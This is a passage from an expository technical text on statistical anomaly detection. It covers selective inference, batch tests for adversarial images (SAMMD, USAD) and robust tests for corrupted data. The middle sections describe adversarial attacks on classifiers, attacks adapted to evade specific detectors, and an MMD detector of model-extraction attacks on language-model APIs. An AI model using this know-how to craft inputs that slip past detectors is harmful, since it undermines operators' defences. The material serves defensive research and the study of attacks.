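In the autoencoder experiment by Tran and colleagues, a hospital with few patient records borrows information from one with many, which is known as domain adaptation. One network maps both hospitals' records to comparable features, and an autoencoder then flags the 5% of records that it reconstructs worst. It would flag 5% even if every patient were healthy, so the flagged records need a second test. The two figures in each cell come from two series of runs, with 120 and 240 repetitions, so the selective rates are uncertain by about four and three percentage points respectively. In simulations, the selective test had more power than both Bonferroni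 and the over-conditioned version for every size of anomaly.

*Statistically Significant k-Nearest Neighbors Anomaly Detection by Selective Inference* (Niihori, Katsuoka and colleagues, 2025) used features from a pretrained image network to inspect small patches of industrial products and materials. One normal patch had an ordinary p-value of 0.040 and a selective p-value of 0.640. For one defective patch, the values were 0.004 and 0.021, so the correction removed the false alarm and kept the true one. These cases are illustrative, but the same pattern held on average across ten image categories and ten tabular datasets.

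The network in this experiment only selects the patches, and the p-value is for the difference in average pixel value between the patch and its nearest neighbour. A scratch that darkens some pixels and lightens others equally would leave that average unchanged, so the test could not confirm it even if the network had found it. Cao and colleagues similarly warn that their own p-values measure differences in the raw input and may miss a semantic abnormality.

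In the Deep SVDD experiments, the selective test had more power than the over-conditioned one on all five tabular datasets and all five image categories. Increasing the number of reference inputs from 5 to 20 hardly changed its power. This makes sense because most of the noise comes from the single input under test. The difference between that input and the mean of m reference inputs has 1 + 1/m times the variance of one input, and this factor falls only from 1.2 to 1.05.

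In *Time Series Anomaly Detection in the Frequency Domain with Statistical Reliability*, Yamada, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in the strength of different frequencies, which can reveal a fault in a machine. Their algorithm finds candidate changes in each frequency separately, then uses simulated annealing, a randomised search, to align changes that occur at about the same time. The test statistic combines several frequencies by summing squares, so its null distribution is a truncated chi instead of a truncated normal.

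In a demonstration with two real changes and one false detection, the ordinary p-values were all 0.000 to three decimal places. The selective p-values were 0.008 and 0.006 for the real changes and 0.752 for the false one. Selective inference corrects for the search that found the changes, but testing three of them still required a multiple-testing correction. At the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017, only the two real changes were significant.

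Yamada and colleagues also tried an older selective test that accounted for the initial search but not for the simulated annealing, and it failed to control false alarms. The selection event has to include every step that influenced the choice, which is a problem when a person takes part. If an operator looks at a chart and discards the changes that seem unconvincing, no formula describes what they would have done with different data.

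The evidence comes from two closely linked research groups, each testing its own method. The power figures for frequency changes cover only the changes that the algorithm located correctly.

### When the noise is not normal

All these methods assume normally distributed noise whose covariance is known or estimated from separate data. Selective tests are more sensitive to this assumption than ordinary ones. The following table shows both false-alarm rates for the earlier detector, which flags scores above 1.5, when the noise is not standard normal. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

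| Actual noise | Ordinary test, all normal days | Selective test, flagged normal days |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.2 | 8.5% | 11% |
| Laplace, standard deviation 1 | 4.9% | 18% |

The Laplace noise barely affects the ordinary test but more than triples the false-alarm rate of the selective test. The selective test conditions on a flag, which moves the calculation into the tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation is worst.

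Experiments have been more reassuring. Cao and colleagues simulated three kinds of non-normal noise, and the false-alarm rate stayed near 5% with all of them. However, one of these, a skew-normal distribution with a shape parameter of 0.3, has a skewness of only about 0.006 and is practically normal. The Laplace distribution and the t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom were more demanding. The false-alarm rate may have held up because the test statistic added up differences in five coordinates, and such a sum is usually closer to normal than its parts.

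The rate also stayed near 5% on the real datasets, with an estimated covariance matrix. Niihori and colleagues chose ten of the 15 available image categories because these appeared to follow a normal distribution, so their image results are weaker evidence on this point. They consider the assumption suitable for industrial inspection but restrictive in the social and life sciences, where the noise is often unknown.

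An operator with enough normal data can check the assumption by running the detector and the selective test on normal inputs not used for training, for the reference sample or for estimating the covariance. The operator then counts the share of flagged inputs with a p-value below 0.05. If the detector flags 5% of normal inputs, 4,000 normal inputs will give about 200 flagged ones, enough to distinguish a share of 5% from a share of 11%.

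### Splitting the data

Data splitting avoids the assumption of normal noise. The operator uses one part of the data to choose a hypothesis, by any method, including by eye, and can then test it on the other part with a permutation test. Training a kernel on held-out data works the same way. The two parts have to be independent, so the operator must again keep all the photographs from a burst in the same part.

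Splitting leaves less data for each step. Suppose a day's score is based on 200 photographs and averages 3 when something is wrong. With all 200 photographs, the detector flags 93% of problem days and the selective test confirms 66% of those flags, so the overall power is 61%. With 100 photographs for each step, the average score falls to 3/√2, or about 2.1. The detector then flags 73% of problem days, and an ordinary one-sided test on the other half confirms 68% of those flags, so the overall power is 50%. The loss comes entirely from flagging fewer problem days, since the confirmation rate is slightly higher after splitting. None of the four sets of experiments compared selective inference with splitting, so the difference on real data is unclear.

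A single photograph or patient record cannot be split into two independent halves. But if the detector is frozen and judges each input separately, as Deep SVDD does, operators can test a new input that it flags without assuming Gaussian noise. They run the detector on a large sample of normal inputs, keep only those it flags, and rank the new input's test statistic among theirs, as for a conformal p-value. If the new input is normal, it is exchangeable with the flagged normal inputs, so the p-value is valid among flagged inputs.

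This uses up reference data quickly. If the detector flags 5% of normal inputs, only 25 of 500 reference photographs remain for the ranking, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/26, or 3.8%. The method also does not work for a detector that always flags the top 5% of a batch, or for a change-point search, because both select based on the whole dataset. In those cases the operator has to split the data or rely on a model of the noise.

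## Detecting adversarial inputs in batches

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. For a photograph x with correct label c, the attacker looks for the change ζ that most increases the classifier's loss L while staying within a budget ε:

x′ = x + ζ, where ζ maximises L(f(x + ζ), c) subject to ‖ζ‖ ≤ ε.

Attackers commonly measure the size of ζ by the largest change to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 4/255 means that no value changes by more than 4, which a person would hardly notice.

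Suppose the operator lets the public upload photographs, and a poacher uploads altered pictures of wolves that the classifier labels as dogs. A detector trained on known attacks may miss other attacks. Statistical adversarial detection instead uses a two-sample test. The operator compares a window of recent uploads with a reference sample of clean photographs, testing the null hypothesis that both come from the same distribution.

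The threshold comes from a permutation test, which assumes only that clean uploads are exchangeable with the reference photographs. The calculation doesn't depend on any attack, so a 5% bound on false alarms holds for clean windows whatever attacks exist. The kind of attack affects only the test's power. However, the operator gets one answer per window instead of one per photograph.

A classifier's error rates give good reason to think that adversarial photographs come from a different distribution than clean ones. Suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of clean photographs and 95% of adversarial ones. The set of photographs it mislabels then has probability 5% under the clean distribution and 95% under the adversarial one, so the two distributions are far apart. But the operator cannot observe this difference without correct labels, so the test needs a statistic that is sensitive to some other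 effect of the attack.

### From pixels to the classifier's features

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used MMD with a Gaussian kernel on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical measurements. They considered a batch size sufficient if the test rejected in all 200 runs. For most attacks, 50 adversarial inputs were enough. The test needed 10 inputs to detect one attack and 100 to detect another, which changed about 16 pixels per digit. It could not detect an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per digit. It accepted about 95% of benign batches, as it should at the 5% level.

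The test became more sensitive when inputs were compared only with training data from the class the model assigned to them. With 50 inputs, it then detected even the one-pixel attack on digits.

Carlini and Wagner reported the same year that the MMD test usually failed to distinguish adversarial from natural data. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and reached the same conclusion. The earlier results probably differed partly because the attacks made larger changes to the images. One of the main attacks on digits in 2017 changed pixels by up to 27.5% of the brightness range, whereas the CIFAR-10 attacks changed them by 2% to 8%.

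A Gaussian kernel on pixels has trouble with small changes because they barely alter any of the similarities that MMD averages. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an attack that changes each by at most 4/255 moves the image a distance of at most √3,072 × 4/255, or 0.87. Two unrelated images are about 20 apart if pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25.

Gao and colleagues made three changes to the test and called the result SAMMD (semantic-aware MMD). They kept the form of the deep kernel described earlier, but took its features from the second-to-last layer of a classifier trained on natural images. An attack works by changing what the classifier computes, so these features must change a lot even when the pixels change little. Because the classifier is already trained, the only parameters left to tune are two bandwidths and the small constant that keeps the kernel characteristic.

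As with the earlier deep kernel, they also tuned these numbers for power on one part of the data and ran the test on the rest. The part used for tuning includes some of the window under test, so the kernel can adapt to an attack nobody has seen before.

Their last change replaced the permutation test with a wild bootstrap, because adversarial data may be dependent. An attacker can make several altered copies of one photograph, for example. Like the wildlife camera's bursts, such near-duplicates make the p-values of a permutation test too small. The wild bootstrap pairs the i-th reference photograph xᵢ with the i-th upload yᵢ and defines

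Hᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ).

The average of Hᵢⱼ over different i and j estimates MMD². To simulate the null hypothesis, the procedure leaves the photographs in order and multiplies each Hᵢⱼ by random weights WᵢWⱼ, which have mean zero. The weights follow

Wₜ = e^(−1/l) Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) εₜ,

where εₜ is standard normal noise. With l = 20, neighbouring weights have a correlation of 0.95, and weights 100 steps apart have almost none. A burst of similar photographs therefore gets similar weights and still acts as a group. This gives approximately correct p-values for large samples, provided that the dependence fades with distance in the sequence.

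In the experiments on dependent images, a tuned kernel test with shuffling had a false-alarm rate above 5%, and the wild bootstrap corrected this. However, the dependent images were all adversarial, and an operator would not mind an alarm on those. The correction matters more when the dependent images are harmless, such as ten frames of the same wolf.

With batches of 500 images, SAMMD had the highest power of all the valid tests against each of the six attacks. It also worked when the attack targeted one network and the features came from a similar one. In later experiments with less similar networks, SAMMD's power against one strong attack fell from over 99% to below 40%.

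### How clean inputs dilute the signal

A real window will usually contain mostly honest uploads. Let P be the distribution of clean photographs, A the distribution of adversarial ones, and π the adversarial share of the uploads. Uploads then come from the mixture Q = (1 − π)P + πA. A mean embedding is an average, so

μ_Q = (1 − π)μ_P + πμ_A, and μ_P − μ_Q = π(μ_P − μ_A).

MMD is the length of this difference, so mixing multiplies MMD by π and MMD² by π². If MMD is 0.5 for a fully adversarial window, it is 0.1 when 20% of the window is adversarial, and MMD² falls from 0.25 to 0.01.

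Under the null hypothesis, the noise in the estimate of MMD² shrinks in proportion to 1/n when both samples have n points. Making up for a 20% mixture therefore takes about 25 times as many photographs in each sample. Enlarging only the window is much less effective, because with n reference points and m uploads the effective sample size is nm/(n + m), which is always less than n. For n = 100, increasing m from 50 to 1,000 raises it only from 33 to 91.

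### Measuring spread and instability

In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) show that attacks are hard to detect in small batches even when every input is adversarial. In one demonstration with the classifier's features, the power of an MMD test fell from 91% with 100 adversarial images to 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. They propose two other statistics based on earlier findings about adversarial examples.

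Variance discrepancy (VD) relies on the finding that attacks push images away from the region where clean images lie, which changes how widely their features spread. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a distribution is one minus the average similarity between two independent draws from it. VD is the squared difference between the spreads of the two samples. In the earlier brightness example, the reference pair {2, 3} has a similarity of 0.607 and a spread of 0.393. The new pair {0, 5} has a similarity of almost 0 and a spread of almost 1, so VD is about (1 − 0.393)², or 0.37.

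MMD can detect differences in spread given large enough samples, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as insensitive to them. Two distributions with different spreads under a Gaussian kernel also have different mean embeddings, so the MMD between them is above zero. VD has the advantage of comparing a single number per sample, while MMD picks up noise from every direction in feature space. However, VD misses attacks that move the features without changing their spread.

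Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) uses a different trace. Many attacks push an image just across the boundary between two classes, where the classifier's response tends to be unstable. PCD measures this as follows:

1. Add random noise to a photograph 200 times and record the classifier's features each time.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of those features, which shows how much they vary and in which directions.
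3. Do this for every photograph, and compute MMD between the two samples of matrices, with a kernel that measures the similarity of matrices.

In a simulation with a two-dimensional classifier, widening the spread of the points raised VD from 0.004 to 0.22 and left PCD at zero. Moving the points closer to the boundary raised PCD from zero to 1.6 and left VD unchanged.

USAD combines the estimates of VD and PCD, which form the vector T, into the statistic TᵀΣ⁻¹T. The matrix Σ is the covariance of the two estimates when both samples are clean, so the statistic gives the noisier estimate less weight and does not count shared information twice. A permutation test sets the threshold. The matrix stays fixed during the permutations, so an operator who wants an exact bound should estimate it from clean photographs outside the test. In the experiments, USAD rejected about 4% of clean batches at the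 5% level.

### Power in small, mixed and hostile batches

The next table gives detection rates for fully adversarial CIFAR-10 batches of 10, 20 and 50 images with ε = 4/255. The standard attack is not designed to evade the test. In the adaptive columns, the attacker knows which statistic each row uses and tries to keep it low.

| Test | Standard, 10 | 20 | 50 | Adaptive, 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
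| SAMMD | 29% | 49% | 83% | not run | not run | not run |
| Best aggregated kernel test | 75% | 98% | 100% | not run | not run | not run |
| PCD | 49% | 83% | 100% | 39% | 71% | 91% |
| VD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | over 99% | 100% |

Adding PCD to VD does not improve detection of the standard attack. But VD alone is weak against an attacker who knows the test, presumably because an attacker can control the spread of the features more easily than their stability. Combining the two works far better against this attacker than using either alone.

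Smaller windows require more tests and so produce more false alarms, which these figures don't include. At 200 uploads a day, windows of ten mean 20 tests a day, so a test at the 5% level produces about one false alarm a day even if every upload is clean.

Zhou and colleagues also used the standard attack to test batches of 50 with clean images mixed in. The table shows rejection rates, and those in the last column are false alarm rates.

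| Adversarial share | 100% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 83% | 34% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Best aggregated kernel test | 100% | 99% | 55% | 10% | 3% to 5% |
| PCD | over 99% | 36% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| VD | 100% | 100% | over 99% | 78% | 6% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 35% | 4% |

At a 20% share, SAMMD rejects no more often than it would by chance. VD still detects most of the batches, partly because mixing two groups creates spread of its own. The spread of the mixture is

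V_Q = (1 − π)V_P + πV_A + π(1 − π)MMD²(P, A).

The last term is the distance between the groups. It adds to the signal if adversarial images are more spread out than clean ones, and partly cancels the signal if they are more tightly clustered. USAD does worse than VD here because PCD contributes mostly noise when the share of adversarial images is low. An operator who uses USAD therefore loses some power against diluted attacks but gains protection against attackers who know the test.

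One test used a stronger attack (ε = 8/255) and 100 reference images. With a 10% adversarial share, USAD's power rose from 65% to 96% as the window grew from 50 to 1,000 images. With a 5% share, it rose only from 15% to 40%. If the poacher supplies two of 200 daily uploads (1%), the detection rate is about 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

If each upload were tested separately at the 5% level, false alarms would far outnumber true ones because so few uploads are adversarial, as with the rare anomalies discussed earlier.

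Weaker alterations are also harder to detect. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, USAD detected at least 96% of fully adversarial batches of 50 images for each of five attacks with ε = 4/255. With ε = 1/255, it detected 14% to 75% of them, depending on the attack.

### Harmless shifts and unidentified inputs

A rejection means that the uploads differ from the reference sample, but the cause may be fog or a new camera model rather than an attack. Grosse and colleagues found that blurring images of digits raised the energy distance, a measure closely related to MMD, from 0.1 to 1.0, while their strongest attack raised it only to 0.6.

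Zhou and colleagues tested a harmless shift using CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to reproduce the CIFAR-10 test set. At a nominal level of 5%, VD flagged 9.8% of these batches and PCD flagged 7.8%. When the thresholds were raised until each statistic flagged only 1%, both still detected more than 99% of the adversarial batches. An operator with examples of acceptable shifts could raise the thresholds in the same way, but the 1% rate would apply only to the shift on which it was measured, with no guarantee for others such as snow or fog. Higher thresholds also make diluted attacks harder to detect.

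An alarm on a batch does not identify which inputs are adversarial. Grosse and colleagues therefore gave the classifier an extra output class and trained it to put adversarial inputs there. On digits, the retrained network detected over 99% of new examples of one attack and 84% of another. On malware, it detected none from the second attack. This approach requires examples of known attacks, a requirement the batch test was meant to avoid.

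Both VD and PCD are sums over the uploads, so an operator can also rank photographs by how much each contributes to the alarm. The operator can use this ranking to decide which photographs to check first, but it has no associated error rate.

For some threats, a batch is the natural unit to test. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies MMD to language-model API traffic to detect attempts to copy a model by querying it repeatedly. A single extraction query can look benign, so the detector flags whole batches. It sets its threshold on past benign traffic and checks its false-positive rate on a separate pool of benign queries.

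### Attackers who know the detector

Detectors of adversarial examples have often failed against attackers who know how the detectors work. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detection methods, and later researchers developed attacks aimed at statistical detectors. The false-alarm bound does not limit how often a detector misses such attacks, because it applies only to clean windows.

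Gao and colleagues tried to evade SAMMD themselves and failed. Only 61% to 89% of the images altered to evade SAMMD still fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack. USAD's results depend more on the attack. In a second adaptive experiment, with very small alterations, it detected only 45% of batches of 50, compared with 100% in the table above. A recent detector that judges images one at a time detected none of the images made to evade it.

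SAMMD and USAD were evaluated here by their own designers, and a determined outsider may find a better attack. The detection rates therefore apply only to the attacks tried so far. An operator who expects a capable attacker has reason to have someone independent try to evade the test before relying on it.

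## Tests that tolerate corrupted data

An intruder who replaces even a few photographs in a test's samples can break exchangeability, in which case the permutation test's bound on false alarms no longer holds.

Suppose the operator compares the mean anomaly score of 500 reference photographs with that of 200 new ones, and the scores have no upper limit. Nothing has changed between the batches, except that an intruder has replaced three of the new photographs with ones that all have the same enormous score. The difference in means now depends almost entirely on which batch those three are in. A random shuffle of all 700 photographs puts all three in the new batch with probability 2.3%, so the p-value is at most about 0.023, and the operator gets a false alarm at the 5% level.

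One enormous score in the archive has the opposite effect. It moves the mean of the archive's 500 scores less than it would move the mean of the new batch's 200, so every shuffle that puts it in the new batch gives a larger difference than the real arrangement. This happens in 29% of shuffles, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.29, however much the other photographs have changed.

Robust tests limit the influence of corrupted points instead of finding and removing them, which was the remedy for contaminated reference samples with conformal p-values.

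### Three models of contamination

A robust guarantee has to state what the adversary can do. Let P be the distribution of clean data and ε the level of contamination.

- Under Huber contamination, the data come from (1 − ε)P + εH, where the adversary chooses H. He can add points of any kind but cannot single out clean points for removal.
- A total-variation neighbourhood contains every distribution Q whose total-variation distance from P is at most ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event.
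- Under adaptive corruption of a fixed fraction, the adversary sees the whole sample of n points and then replaces up to εn of them with anything he likes.

The total-variation neighbourhood is larger than the Huber one because it also lets the adversary remove chosen kinds of normal data. If 3% of normal photographs show bats, Huber contamination with ε = 5% leaves at least 2.85% showing bats, but a total-variation adversary with the same ε can remove them all. In both models the adversary is oblivious, meaning he chooses the contaminated distribution before the sample is drawn.

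### Clipping the likelihood ratio

In 1965, Peter Huber found the best test for the first two models when the clean distributions P₀ (null) and P₁ (alternative) are known. The ordinary test multiplies the likelihood ratios p₁(x)/p₀(x) of the observations, so a single extreme ratio can decide the result. Huber's test clips each ratio to a range from c′ to c″ before multiplying.

The limits depend on ε. Under Huber contamination, the upper one solves

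(1 − ε) × [P₀(ratio < c″) + P₁(ratio ≥ c″)/c″] = 1,

and a similar equation gives the lower one. In the fogged-lens example, anomaly scores are normal with standard deviation 1, and their mean rises from 0 to 1. The ratio for a score x is exp(x − ½). With ε = 5%, the limits are c″ = 2.59 and c′ = 1/2.59 = 0.39, so the test treats every score above 1.45 as 1.45 and every score below −0.45 as −0.45.

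Suppose the lens is clear and four photographs have ordinary scores, but a corrupted file gives the fifth a score of 12:

| Score | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 12 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 98,716 | 12,088 |
| Clipped ratio | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 2.59 | 0.37 |

A single file makes the ordinary ratio favour a fogged lens by 12,000 to one, while the clipped ratio still favours a clear lens. Scores also need clipping at the lower end, because a score of −12 would multiply the ordinary product by about 0.000004 and cancel the evidence of a real change.

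### Least-favourable pairs

The clipped ratio is a likelihood ratio between two contaminated distributions, Q₀ and Q₁. Huber showed that this pair, called the least-favourable pair, is the hardest to tell apart.

In the example, 7.3% of clean scores are above 1.45 when the lens is clear. Q₀ scales the clean distribution down by 5% and puts all the contamination above 1.45, which raises the share of scores there to 12.0%. It spreads the contamination so that the ratio of Q₁ to Q₀ is a constant 2.59 in this region. Q₁ does the same in the other direction, adding points below −0.45 that make a fogged lens look clear.

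Q₀ is the worst case because it makes high clipped ratios as likely as contamination allows. For example, suppose a test rejects when one photograph's clipped ratio is at least 1, which happens when its score is at least 0.5. A clean score from a clear lens is that high with probability 30.9%. Contamination can raise this to at most 0.95 × 30.9% + 5% = 34.3%, and Q₀ reaches that maximum because all of its extra points have scores above 0.5. Q₀ also reaches the maximum for every other cutoff up to 2.59. High products of clipped ratios over many independent photographs are therefore also most likely under Q₀. If a test based on this product controls its errors for Q₀ and Q₁, it controls them for every other contaminated distribution in the model.

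With this protection, the operator needs about twice as many photographs in the worst case, because the average log-likelihood ratio per photograph after the lens fogs is 0.26 for the least-favourable pair, compared with 0.5 without contamination or clipping.

### Clipped bets

Huber's test stops when the product of clipped ratios leaves a fixed interval, but he did not explain how to choose that interval for a target false-alarm rate. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, solve this by turning the clipped ratio into a bet. The payoff for an observation x is

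clipped ratio at x / (average clipped ratio under P₀ + (c″ − c′)ε).

The clipped ratio always lies between c′ and c″, so an adversary who changes the distribution by at most ε in total variation can raise its average by at most (c″ − c′)ε. The denominator is therefore at least as large as the contaminated average, so the expected payoff under the null hypothesis is at most 1.

This also holds at every step given the past, so the bettor's wealth is a test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The adversary may look at all earlier observations before choosing how to contaminate the next one. This wealth is an e-process, the running version of an e-value.

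In the fogged-lens example, the denominator is 0.92 + 0.11 = 1.03, so no photograph can multiply wealth by more than 2.52. Wealth starts at 1, so it takes at least four photographs to reach 20. When the lens is fogged and the data are uncorrupted, log-wealth grows by 0.29 per photograph on average, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary bet, so the alarm sounds after roughly ten photographs instead of six. If an adversary disguises 5% of the foggy photographs as clear ones, growth falls to 0.20, and the alarm sounds after about 15.

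These figures come from direct calculation. Saha and Ramdas's general lower bound on the growth rate is negative here, so it does not guarantee that the test works. The bound is informative for small ε, and they prove that the growth rate approaches the ordinary 0.5 as ε goes to zero.

The 5% limit applies to each photograph given the past, not to the stream as a whole. An intruder who fully controls four consecutive photographs can multiply wealth by 40 and may set off a false alarm, even though those four are only 2% of a day's 200.

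If the operator does not know P₁, he can estimate it from past photographs with a method that resists outliers, such as estimating the mean with the median. He then recalculates the clipping limits at each step. For a composite null, the denominator uses the largest average value of the clipped ratio under any clean distribution in the null.

### The sample cost of a stronger adversary

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) shows that an adaptive adversary, who sees the whole dataset, is only a little more dangerous than an oblivious one when both clean distributions are known and have finitely many outcomes. The paper compares the number of samples required to bring the sum of the two worst-case error probabilities down to 10%. For any fixed δ > 0, the number required under adaptive contamination at level ε lies, up to a constant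 factor, between the numbers required under oblivious contamination at levels (1 − δ)ε and (1 + δ)ε.

The clipped test helps explain this result. Its log-likelihood ratio is a sum of bounded terms, one per observation. The best way for an adversary who sees everything to cause a false alarm is to replace the lowest terms with the highest possible ones. A total-variation adversary can do almost the same thing before the data are drawn, by moving probability from outcomes with low ratios to outcomes with high ones.

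The contamination models are similarly close in difficulty. Testing under total-variation contamination at level ε is harder than under Huber contamination at level 2ε by at most a constant factor. Vallinayagam and colleagues also find the least-favourable pair for subtractive contamination, in which the adversary can only delete data, such as selected photographs. This model, too, is comparable to the others after ε is rescaled by a constant.

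However, a small increase in ε can greatly increase the number of samples a test needs. Suppose an error code appears in none of a working camera's photographs and 1% of a faulty camera's, with no other difference between them. A total-variation adversary can bring these rates to 0.4% and 0.6% at ε = 0.4%, and to 0.49% and 0.51% at ε = 0.49%. The gap is a tenth as large in the second case, so the operator needs about 100 times as many photographs. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of distributions, the number of samples needed can jump even when the relative increase in ε is vanishingly small.

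Underestimating ε can be worse. In some cases, when a clipped test is calibrated for slightly too little contamination, its error probabilities add up to nearly 1 in large samples, which is about as bad as guessing at random. Setting ε to an upper limit on the contamination is therefore safer than using a best estimate, though it may require many more samples. If ε is below roughly the squared Hellinger distance between the clean distributions, a standard measure of how easy they are to tell apart, the number of samples needed rises by at most a constant factor.

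### Taking advantage of easy alternatives

A least-favourable pair gives the best worst-case performance, but the resulting test may be slow to detect a change much larger than the worst case. The test also requires an alternative that is separate from the null. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) tests a total-variation neighbourhood against all distributions outside it, for data with a finite number of categories, and its test adapts to the actual change.

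Suppose the classifier normally labels 50% of photographs wolf, 30% deer and 20% dog, and the operator tolerates a total-variation distance of 5%. The shares then change to 30% wolf, 30% deer and 40% dog, so the ratios of new to old shares are 0.6, 1 and 2. If the bettor knew the new shares, her best payoffs would be these ratios clipped to 0.67, 1 and 1.6. The clipped values equal the ratios of the new shares to 45%, 30% and 25%, which is the permitted distribution closest to the new one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Her log-wealth would grow by 0.066 per photograph on average, so her wealth would reach 20 after about 45 photographs.

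The actual bettor does not know the new shares, so she estimates them from past counts and bets as if the estimates were correct. Saha and Ramdas prove that with three categories, her expected log-wealth after n photographs is at most ln((n + 1)(n + 2)/2) below the informed bettor's. As α shrinks, this difference becomes negligible and the expected time to an alarm approaches the best possible, a property they call asymptotic instance optimality.

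At ordinary error levels, the loss from learning can be large. After 100 photographs, the bound on this loss is 8.5, more than the 6.6 the informed bettor has gained. The theory guarantees an expected log-wealth of ln 20 only after about 194 photographs, although the real delay may be shorter.

### A permutation test for corrupted samples

All these clipped tests require a known clean distribution, but the wildlife operator has only samples. *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption* (Schrab and Kim, 2025) adapts the permutation test to this case. Its two-sample test, dcMMD, controls false alarms even if an adversary sees both samples and replaces up to r points in total, where the operator chooses r.

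Let n and m be the sample sizes, and let K be the largest value of the kernel, which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel. The test works as follows:

1. Compute MMD for the real arrangement and for B random shuffles. This is the square root of the usual estimate of MMD², with pairs of a point and itself included so that it cannot be negative.
2. Find the ordinary permutation threshold q, the (1 − α) quantile of these values.
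3. Calculate how much one replaced point can change MMD, which is at most Δ = √(2K) / min(n, m).
4. Reject if the real arrangement's MMD exceeds q + 2rΔ.

The factor of 2 is needed because the adversary can affect both sides of the comparison. Replacing r points can raise the MMD of the real arrangement by up to rΔ and lower the MMD of every shuffle by up to rΔ, which lowers q by up to rΔ as well. So if the corrupted data pass the higher threshold, the clean data would have passed the ordinary one, which happens with probability at most α under the null hypothesis.

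If ε = r/min(n, m), the threshold rises by 2ε√(2K), which is about 0.14 when ε = 0.05 and K = 1. The largest possible MMD is √(2K), or about 1.41, so protecting against 5% corruption raises the threshold by a tenth of the maximum. With 500 reference photographs and 200 new ones, ε = 0.05 allows for only ten corrupted photographs among the 700, because ε is r divided by the smaller sample size.

More data reduce q but not this increase, so some shifts remain undetectable at any sample size. If the scores are normal with standard deviation 1 and the kernel is Gaussian with σ = 1, the test will not detect a mean shift smaller than 0.32 standard deviations (an MMD of 0.14), even with unlimited clean data. Schrab and Kim's general condition guarantees detection in large samples when MMD exceeds 4rΔ, here 0.28, which corresponds to a shift of 0.66 standard deviations.

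A shift that affects a small share of the inputs is also hard to detect. Mixing in a share π of altered inputs multiplies MMD by π (see the discussion of adversarial batches). Even if the altered photographs are as different from normal ones as the kernel allows, a share below 10% gives an MMD below 0.14. A test protected against 5% corruption therefore cannot detect a poacher who supplies 2% of the uploads. If ε is 0.5 or more, the test can never reject.

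Schrab and Kim prove that, when the samples have comparable sizes, the smallest MMD that dcMMD reliably detects is within a constant factor of the best that any test can achieve. This smallest MMD is of order 1/√n without corruption and r/n with heavy corruption. Protecting against roughly √n corrupted points therefore increases it by only a constant factor. With 10,000 photographs in each sample, √n corresponds to about 100 corrupted photographs, or 1%. In their experiments, dcMMD had much higher power than robust tests adapted from differential privacy.

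### Small changes to every point

dcMMD counts how many points have changed, not how far they have moved. Liu and Briol (2025), in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, point out that its guarantee therefore does not cover a mild perturbation of all the samples. An adversary who adds faint noise to every new photograph has corrupted the whole batch.

Total variation also ignores how far points move. Suppose a software update rounds anomaly scores to two decimal places. No score moves by more than 0.005, yet the total-variation distance between the continuous and rounded scores is 1, the maximum. MMD is better suited to this case. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ, moving every point by at most d changes MMD by at most d/σ, so with σ = 1 the rounding changes it by at most 0.005.

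One way to tolerate corrupted data is to let the null hypothesis include every distribution within a set kernel distance of the clean one. In *Kernel Robust Hypothesis Testing*, Sun and Zou (2022) put maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) balls around the training samples for both the null and the alternative, and design tests for the worst distributions in those balls.

Liu and Briol do something similar for goodness-of-fit tests, which compare one sample with a specified model. No model is exactly right, so an ordinary test rejects every model once the sample is large enough. They show that existing kernel goodness-of-fit tests are not robust even to mild departures from the model. Their test uses the kernel Stein discrepancy, a relative of MMD that compares a sample directly with a model's density, to check whether the data lie within a certain distance of the model. The operator has to choose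 that distance, and a larger one makes the test less sensitive.

These balls prevent false alarms caused by small changes. They do not help if an adversary makes small changes to hide a real shift.

### Adversarially trained kernels

*Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), was an early study of this second problem. They started with pairs of samples that the tests could easily tell apart and let an adversary who knew the tests slightly alter every point in one sample. On MNIST, the largest change per pixel was 0.05, whereas attacks on digit classifiers may need up to 0.3. Most of the tests lost nearly all their power. Running six tests and rejecting if any one rejected worked better, but detected only 21% of the altered MNIST samples. Even that is weak evidence of power, because six tests at the 5% level can have a combined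 false-alarm rate of up to 30%.

As a defence, Xu and colleagues trained a deep kernel on altered samples. This adversarial training maximises the lowest signal-to-noise ratio, MMD²/σ₁, that small changes to the data can produce, whereas ordinary training maximises the ratio on clean data. The next table shows detection rates at the 5% level.

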